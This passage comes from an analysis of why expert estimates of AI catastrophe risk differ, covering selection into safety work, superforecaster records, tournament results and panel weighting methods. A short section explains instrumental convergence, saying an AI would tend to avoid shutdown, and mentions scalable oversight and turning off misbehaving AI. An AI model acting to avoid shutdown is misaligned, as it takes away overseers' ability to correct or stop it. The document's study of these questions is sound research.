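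An analyst can also apply the same rule in reverse to estimate the views of the population the specialists came from. Four equal groups with estimates of 10%, 20%, 35% and 70% roughly match the summit's mean and quartiles. If people's chances of becoming specialists were proportional to their estimates, weighting each group by one divided by its estimate would undo the selection. This lowers the mean from 34% to about 21% and the median from 25% to about 14%. Both are still well above the 5% that published researchers gave to a similar event.

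Either entry is more selective than in the model, or something after entry raised the estimates. Nobody in the summit results gave less than 5%, which favours the first explanation. About 7% of the model's entrants put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, so a random sample of 59 entrants should include about four such people. Weighting the responses cannot correct for the absence of people who never entered.

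### Four explanations for the same numbers

Specialists may give high estimates because people who are already concerned about AI risk are more likely to enter the field. Three other possible explanations are that studying the subject teaches people that the risk is high, that specialists absorb the views of the people around them, and that their jobs reward high estimates.

We can't tell from a single poll whether safety researchers give higher estimates because of self-selection or because of what they learned in the field. Suppose the 1,000 researchers entered safety work by lottery instead, so that the 74 winners began with the same spread of opinion as everyone else. Several years of reading then changed their minds, until about 5 put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 14 at 5%, 30 at 20% and 25 at 50%. A poll of safety researchers would give a median of 20% and a mean of 26%, the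 same as in the model without learning. The median among people outside the field would be 1% in both cases.

The ESPAI has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The respondents who had thought most about machines smarter than people gave a median four points higher than those who had hardly thought about them. Grace and colleagues note that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that worried people may also think about the subject more. If they do, learning accounts for less than four points of the difference. Learning might have a larger effect on people who study the subject full time, but four points is much smaller than the gap between published researchers and the summit.

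Learning more about AI risk can also mislead people when most of what they read comes from one side. A forecaster who put the risk at around 10% made this argument against much higher estimates. A small, clever community has spent years building the case that AI will be catastrophic, and no comparable group has worked as hard on the case against. People who find the idea silly when they first hear it move on without writing a careful rebuttal. Newcomers who stay then find a good answer to each of their objections and may reasonably change their minds, even though the arguments available to them were a selected sample. The forecaster's own comparison was with evolutionary biologists, who have also written far more than their critics, so the imbalance doesn't show that the worried side is wrong.

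The effect of social influence is harder to determine because it can raise or lower estimates. The same forecaster suspected that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the safety community lives, tends to raise people's estimates for social reasons. But another member of that community recalled feeling uneasy about writing 65% in a 2020 survey, because they expected reputable colleagues to write about 10% and didn't want to seem strange. They wrote 65% anyway, but had noticed themselves giving lower numbers when talking to people who might be put off by high ones.

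One argument for discounting safety researchers' estimates is that their jobs and standing depend on other people believing the risk is high. Defenders of the field reply that safety work is a poor route to wealth or fame, and that people with these skills can easily find other jobs. They also point out that AI developers have the opposite incentive, since they profit when people think the risk is low. This reply seems right, but it doesn't rule out bias. Incentives could be used to explain any estimate from anyone, so the argument needs separate evidence, such as whether people lower their estimates after they leave the field.

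### Familiarity with safety ideas

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field (2025), is the most direct attempt to explain the disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. He also invited doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in.

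Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. Avoiding shutdown is an example, because a system that someone has switched off can't achieve any goal. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

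Respondents who knew the literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other respondents. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

The data support that suggestion only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers, 9% of the sample, could have produced most of this correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If their familiarity also averaged halfway between the top two levels, as one might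 expect from their job, the difference between the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.21, even if familiarity were unrelated to the belief within each group.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to detecting learning because it randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

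Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey after the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, whereas a safety researcher may spend years on the subject. The result makes it unlikely that a single good article convinces many sceptics, but it has little bearing on the effect of long study.

### What following entrants would show

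Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the same people before they enter the field and again over the years that follow.

| Explanation | Estimates at entry, compared with people who stay out | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by concern | Already higher | None on average |
| Learning from study | Similar | Moves with what people read, wherever they work |
| Social influence | Similar | Moves towards the views of close colleagues |
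| Incentives | Similar | Rises with dependence on the job, falls after leaving |

More than one of these explanations is probably true, so it would be useful to measure how large each effect is. A student might read an alarming argument, become worried and apply for a job in safety six months later. A study that first surveyed people on their first day at work would count all of that worry as selection, so the first survey needs to take place while they are still students.

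A study of how working in AI safety changes people's estimates also has to track those who leave the field. Suppose 100 people enter the field, each estimating a 20% probability of AI catastrophe, and within five years half of them lower their estimate to 5% and leave. The 50 who stay still estimate 20%, so a poll comparing them with newcomers who also estimate 20% would find no difference, even though the average among the original 100 had fallen to 12.5%.

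Fellowships offer a way to remove selection almost entirely. When a programme has more good applicants than places, its organisers could draw lots among those they can't rank and, a year or two later, ask both winners and losers for their estimates. Any difference beyond chance would come from the winners' experience in the field. To separate the effect of the reading from the effect of colleagues, the organisers could give some of the losers the same reading list. They could give others a list that adds the strongest sceptical arguments, to test whether one-sided reading explains the difference.

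Keeping people in such a study would be the main practical problem. Most respondents to the first ESPAI did not answer the follow-up in 2019.

### When worried people leave other groups

Self-selection could also lower estimates in other professions. A forecaster or engineer who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone might leave to work on AI safety, and those who remain would then be less worried on average than the profession was before. Defenders of the safety field reasonably raise this point against critics who treat forecasters' low estimates as the neutral standard.

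Researchers who leave AI laboratories do not always move to safety work. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was leaving the industry altogether. A survey of current laboratory staff would miss him and everyone else who resigned out of worry.

In the entry model, though, the effect on the people left behind is small. After the 74 entrants leave, the mean among the remaining 926 falls from 7.4% to 5.9%, and the median stays at 1%. The entrants make up the whole safety field, but they were only a small part of the group they left. More generally, if the most worried tenth of any group leaves, the median of those who remain is at the original group's 45th percentile, so the median would not drop much unless a very large share of the group left.

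The effect could be bigger in a small pool such as the superforecasters. It would be biggest for the highest estimate in a group, because one resignation can remove it.

### A comparison with philosophers of religion

Philosophy has a well-known case of specialists who disagree with their wider profession. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 47% of those they contacted replied. About 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion.

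Few atheist philosophers treat the prevalence of theism among philosophers of religion as a reason to believe in God. The usual explanation is that religious people are especially interested in whether God exists, so belief comes before specialisation. Helen De Cruz later asked philosophers of religion why they chose the subject, and many said their faith had led them to it. The specialists know the arguments better than their colleagues, but their agreement adds little evidence if most of them already believed in God before they read the arguments.

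The comparison with religious philosophers only partly fits AI safety researchers. Many religious philosophers grew up with their beliefs, but hardly anyone grows up believing that misaligned AI will end the world. Most adults who believe this must have encountered an argument for it. Even if their concern came before their career, it may have come from learning, which would make it better evidence than an inherited belief. How much better depends on whether they also encountered the counterarguments.

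Selection also doesn't make a belief false. In the entry model, the specialists' median would be 20% whether the true risk were 1%, 20% or something else, so it is poor evidence about the risk. The population's median of 1% isn't an unbiased measure of the risk either, because it only reflects what people thought before anyone studied the matter closely.

### Estimates that people volunteer

In September 2026, staff at the leading AI companies began giving their own estimates in public. On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed and added the estimate of more than 10% that Shendruk criticises. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine researchers and executives within three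 days.

Zeteo's list has no sampling frame, meaning a list of the laboratory staff who could have been included. It therefore has no response rate, and there is no way to count the people who read Coxon's posts and thought them overblown. If a company employed 1,000 researchers and only 3% of them put the probability of extinction above 10%, those 30 people could fill a list like Zeteo's three times. The list might look exactly the same if the share were 60%. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that the worry was common among her peers, which may well be true, but her peers are also a selected sample.

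The statements weren't independent either. Hubinger was responding to Coxon, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was responding to Hubinger. Posts with tens of millions of views had already framed the subject as whether AI could kill everyone and mentioned a figure of 10%. Wolfe said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction. Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*) but gave no number. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. "At least 10%" could mean 10% or 60%, so it can't go into an average.

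News coverage can make one estimate look like several. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and many other reports that week led with the same estimate, Hubinger's.

Volunteered statements still show that particular people with inside knowledge hold these views. They are also evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, at least when they come from people who had already given up their jobs, such as Coxon and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. If he is right, the probabilities that current employees give in public may be lower than their private estimates, even though the most worried employees are more likely to speak up.

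Lists of famous people's p(doom) have similar problems. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% for Elon Musk, and reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. Scribner warns that some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. A similar list by Shendruk gives 10–30% for Musk, more than 0% for Sam Altman, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

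None of the five people on the list has a definite figure between 0% and 10%, where more than half of the ESPAI's answers fall. People become known for their p(doom) because it is striking or because they run an AI company. News outlets are unlikely to report an associate professor's estimate of "about 4%", so the list is a poor guide to how opinion is spread among experts.

Shendruk complains that readers have to trust the source of such numbers instead of the method. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of existential risk have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, partly agrees. Scribner reports that Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% in August 2026 and said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

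The criticism is strongest against estimates that famous people give without reasons. Hubinger supported his 10% estimate by saying that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Other researchers can examine and dispute that claim without trusting him, which they can't do with the 10% alone.

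## Forecasters chosen for their record

Superforecasters are the only people in these surveys who qualified by making predictions that someone later checked. In the 2022 tournament they put the chance of human extinction from AI far lower than the AI specialists did. Their record is good evidence that they can predict events a few months away, but much weaker evidence that they can predict extinction. The tournament's first scored results don't favour either group's view of the risk.

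### How someone becomes a superforecaster

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, signed up thousands of online volunteers, who gave probabilities for the outcomes of more than 500 events, such as Russia's 2012 presidential election. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project picked the most accurate 2% each year, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together.

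IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 60% chance of staying in office and a 40% chance of losing it. If the president stays, the score is

$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + (0 - 0.4)^2 = 0.32$$

Forecasters can be ranked by Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who gives a president a 40% chance of leaving office scores 0.72 if the president leaves, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a person who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time would average 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. The best superforecaster in the tournament's second year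 scored 0.14.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the ranking were pure luck, only about 2% would have. Some of that persistence may come from spending the following year in teams with other very good forecasters. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the project's win to training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts, as well as to selecting the best forecasters. But Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, so the record at least partly measures the person's own skill.

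### Who joined the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in subjects such as nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

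Everyone in the tournament had volunteered. One call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It described the subject as threats to humanity, and the first step for interested readers was to answer questions about their views on existential risk. Unlike most ESPAI invitees, anyone who applied through the forum knew the subject before applying and probably already spent time among people who take it seriously.

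According to the tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a rough measure of those ties and a loose sign of belief, and the 42% covers all the experts, not only the AI specialists. If, hypothetically, experts with such ties averaged 10% for extinction and the others averaged 2%, the experts' mean would be 5.4%. With the superforecasters' share of meetup-goers, it would be 2.7%. An imbalance of this kind could plausibly double the experts' figure, but the actual gap between the two groups' medians was nearly eightfold.

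Far more experts than superforecasters dropped out (51% against 19%). Since 163 of the 169 participants gave a figure for extinction from AI, most of those who left had apparently already answered, and their leaving probably had little effect on the medians. The tournament did lose their later revisions and their side of the discussion. Another commenter argued that entering a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a busy academic, so the experts who took part were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. That seems plausible, though nobody tested the participants' personalities.

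The participants had more reason to think hard than someone filling in a 16-minute questionnaire, because they could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay for forecasts about whether humanity would survive, so it rewarded long-range forecasts through reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came.

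### What the two groups answered

In the tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median estimates of the probability that AI would cause each.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Specialists' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
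| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In relative terms, the two groups disagreed more about whether AI could kill a great many people soon than about whether it could do so eventually. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

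The nuclear and biological specialists lacked the AI specialists' knowledge of AI, but their median of 2% for extinction by 2100 was much closer to the AI specialists' answer than to the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI is therefore probably not the main reason the AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed. Unlike the superforecasters, the nuclear and biological specialists entered the tournament by the same route as the AI specialists, and many had chosen careers studying how large numbers of people might die.

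Answers varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analysed all participants' answers together as yearly risks. Converted back to the whole period, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers ran from about one in a million to about 37%. Another seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo left these answers out, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, and assumed that these people meant "astronomically low". That is probably right, but zero is a strange answer from people known for handling probabilities carefully.

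Another way to pick out the best forecasters is by their reciprocal scores. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists (only five people) had 0.24%. These medians support the lower estimates only if reciprocal scores show who is right about extinction, which is doubtful. Superforecasters predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom Hadshar describes as a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so a high score can come from knowing what one's friends think.

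### What a short-range record can test

The case for trusting superforecasters is that, unlike safety researchers, they have given probabilities that matched reality over hundreds of questions, and few of them have a career that depends on AI being dangerous or harmless. According to Kokotajlo, they were also more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days.

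But 300 days is much shorter than 78 years. The tournament questions mostly covered events between a month and a year away, so forecasters learned quickly when they were wrong and could adjust. Nobody making forecasts about 2100 will get such quick feedback. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five or ten.

The scores are also a poor measure of how well people judge rare events. IARPA's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Even if they had included many unlikely dangers, judging those well would barely have improved a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose a long list of disasters each have a true probability of 3%, and a forecaster says 0.38% for all of them. Compared with saying 3%, this worsens the forecaster's score by an average of 0.0014 points per question.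 The difference between a middling forecaster and the best superforecaster was more than a hundred times larger. A person could therefore underestimate rare disasters eightfold and still finish in the top 2%.

The habits that earn forecasters a good record may also lower their estimates of AI risk. Forecasters in the project reported which of its training principles they had used for each forecast, and the only one significantly linked to better accuracy was looking at comparison classes, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well for questions about the coming year, because most regimes survive and most potential wars don't break out. For AI, the estimate depends on the class chosen. Past technologies have never wiped out humanity, which suggests a tiny probability, but species that met a more capable competitor have often done badly. *AI existential risk probabilities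 are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is too unlike past events for this method to give odds at all. If so, selecting people who reason well from past frequencies will tend to produce a group with low estimates, for much the same reason that entry into safety work produces a group with high ones. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

Not all forecasters with good records agree with the superforecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did very well in a 2023 contest, and Hadshar lists its forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 as 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that another successful forecasting team, Samotsvety, also gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that these were a few handpicked cases with strong ties to one community.

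### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and that September the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

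So superforecasters' selection gave them an advantage over the public, but not over specialists. Even the advantage over the public needs qualifying, because individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited both rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

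The participants underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
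| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are not independent evidence for trusting the experts. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, based on the average probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

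The specialists' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the specialists 600,000. The specialists also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and on that subject they were less wrong. This pattern looks more like general optimism about the pace of technology than special insight into AI.

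Underestimating AI progress could still have affected the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. Those who answered a survey after the tournament had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they put extinction by 2100 at 1%. But that question didn't specify AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so the wording may explain part of the increase. Their 2022 figures are probably lower than the ones they would give after several years of rapid progress, but it's hard to say how much lower.

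Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks also doesn't establish accuracy in forecasting catastrophe. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate. Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a modest link, but siding with the better forecasters wouldn't settle the argument, because they disagree with each other about the risk.

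Forecasts over a shorter period have since done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, though their median was 20 points too low for Cybench, which measures hacking ability. This suggests that the tournament's errors came partly from looking almost three years ahead, in which case forecasts for 2100 may be even less reliable.

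The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even if one group's forecasts prove clearly more accurate, that would test views about AI progress and have little direct bearing on whether advanced AI kills people.

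### The same people, a different answer box

Alongside the tournament, the institute ran the survey of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite. Asked for percentages, the 912 graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

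Changing the answer box, without changing who was asked, changed the estimate by a factor of 600,000 (2% versus 1 in 30 million). The differences between groups were thousands of times smaller. The AI specialists' median in the tournament was eight times the superforecasters', and the safety leaders' 25% is about 65 times the superforecasters' figure.

The second answers aren't necessarily closer to what the respondents believed. The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples, and the examples most likely caused much of the difference. Someone who has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president may write a number with seven zeros because such numbers now seem normal. Percentages push answers the other way, since many people see 1% as the smallest sensible answer. Neither figure can then be treated as a considered opinion about extinction.

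One of the institute's employees, in a personal comment, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be comfortable converting odds into percentages. This is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If switching formats had a sixth of the effect on an expert that it had on the graduates, measured in powers of ten, it would still change the expert's estimate about ninefold, slightly more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

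The experiment doesn't by itself explain that gap, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format. The format would have to affect the groups differently. For example, experts might treat 1% as a natural minimum while superforecasters are willing to write 0.01%. The zeros and tiny fractions among the superforecasters' answers are consistent with this, but also with a real difference in belief. The experiment more directly undermines confidence in the size of anyone's estimate. The claim that superforecasters really are less worried than AI specialists is easier to believe than the claim that the right number for either group is close to the one they wrote down.

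### Weighting people by their accuracy

An analyst who thinks accuracy matters doesn't have to choose between the groups. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests each expert and gives the better performers more weight. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give low, middle and high values, meant to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true value.

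With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001.

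Calibration alone would reward people who give enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For an expert $e$ with calibration $C_e$ and information $I_e$, the weight is

$$w_e \propto \begin{cases} C_e \, I_e & \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off below which the expert's answers don't count at all. The analyst then averages the experts' answers to the real question using these weights.

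The method assumes that people who do well on the test will also do well on the real question. This is plausible when an engineer is tested on valves in existing reactors and then estimates how often a new reactor's valves will fail, because the two tasks require similar knowledge and the likely mistakes are similar. It would be much less plausible if the test were about bridge repairs.

The choice of test could determine the estimated probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% are the only two estimates, and the group that does better on the test gets nine times the weight of the other. Testing on the AI benchmark questions would favour the specialists and give a combined estimate of 2.7%, while testing on the climate technology questions would favour the superforecasters and give 0.6%. Using all 38 questions would weight the groups about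 equally and give 1.7%.

Weighting individuals instead of groups shifts the mean only if the weights are correlated with the estimates, and the same is true of response propensities. In the tournament, accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were almost uncorrelated, so moderate weights based on accuracy would leave the mean roughly where it was. Very steep weights could move it a long way, but mainly because the result would then depend on what a few top scorers happened to believe.

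A better test would use questions closer to AI catastrophe itself, such as whether AI will cause a disaster of a given size within five years. But large disasters are rare. If the test asked about twenty events, each with a true probability of 3%, there would be a better than even chance that none would happen, and the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities would then score best. Questions about smaller and more common harms would give faster results, but using them assumes that someone who can predict an AI accident that kills 50 people can also judge the chance of one that kills everybody.

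## Invited panels of mixed specialists

Organisers who invite a panel can decide which kinds of expert they want and approach people of each kind. This lets them include economists, who are left out of surveys of machine-learning authors, and people who aren't worried about AI, who are almost entirely left out of polls of safety leaders. But the organisers' decisions about who counts as an expert, and in what proportions to include each kind, affect the result.

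### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found its members

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. The institute looked in four communities for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the numbers.

| Community | Main sources of names | On the list | Took part | Share |
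|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, lead authors of top-rated conference papers, professors in leading departments | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | Authors on AI and growth, a standing panel of prominent US economists, conference speakers | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading models, technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
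| Policy specialists | Research staff at think tanks | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the 59 who are not in the table probably came through referrals. The institute asked people it had invited to name two others they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and it sent another 172 invitations as a result. If all 59 came this way, about a third of the people referred took part, nearly five times the rate on the original lists. Asking for likely opponents is sensible because people otherwise tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

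The organisers also chose whom to invite within each community. For think tanks, they listed 62 organisations, or AI programmes within them, and first invited up to five randomly chosen researchers from each. A tiny organisation could therefore receive as many of the first invitations as a programme at RAND, one of the largest American think tanks. Where few people accepted, the organisers invited more.

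By current job, the 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute did not cap the size of any group, but it gives each group a quarter of the total weight when it calculates results. Before any other adjustment, one policy specialist therefore counts about two-thirds as much as one computer scientist.

Two other groups answer the same questions. The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. It also recruited about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into its earlier online studies. It weights their answers to match the national population.

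### Who accepted the invitation

The institute compared the experts who answered the first survey with its original list of invitees. About 14% of the invitees had ties to effective altruism, but 28% of the respondents did. The definition of these ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

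By those figures, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to end up in the panel, which is above the range of 1 to 2 that seemed plausible for concerned researchers in the ESPAI. People with such ties don't necessarily give high estimates of risk, but this is one of the few measurements of how something close to concern affects who takes part, and it fits what critics of these surveys suspect. The ratio may overstate the difference in willingness, because the respondents included people who came through referrals and later rounds of invitations. LEAP also requires far more commitment than a 16-minute questionnaire. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and can earn $2,000 a year.

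To correct the imbalance, the institute uses raking, which adjusts respondents' weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the list on all of them. Raking hardly changed the forecasts in the first three surveys. The typical shift among experts was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. But those surveys covered subjects such as mathematics tests, electricity use and driverless taxis, and ties to effective altruism could matter much more for a question about mass death.

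Even if every panel member with such ties gave an estimate above the median, reducing their share from 28% to 14% would lower the median only to about the original respondents' 42nd percentile. That change could be noticeable if opinions are spread out, but it couldn't make a worried panel look unworried.

Like other weighting methods, raking also cannot correct for any differences in opinion between the people who accepted and colleagues with the same job and background who declined. Fewer than 30 laboratory staff took part, and the weights roughly double their influence.

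Nonresponse can bias the superforecasters' figures much less. Because 60 of the 67 invited took part, the median for all 67 must lie between the respondents' 44th and 56th percentiles, whatever the other seven think. Only 7% of the invited experts accepted, so their answers place no limit on the median for everyone invited. The institute is therefore comparing nearly all the invited superforecasters with a small fraction of the invited experts.

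The number of experts who completed the survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. By February 2026 about 231 were answering. Weighting can't correct for these losses if sceptics were more likely to leave. The institute could test whether they were, because it has earlier answers from everyone who took part and then dropped out.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps when opinion is changing. Over the nine months to spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A similar rise between two rounds of the ESPAI might only mean that different people had replied, but a panel's organisers can rule that out by comparing only those who answered both times. However, regular members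 become less typical of their professions. They can see one another's forecasts and all read the same background figures, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges could make their answers less independent.

### What the panel said about catastrophe

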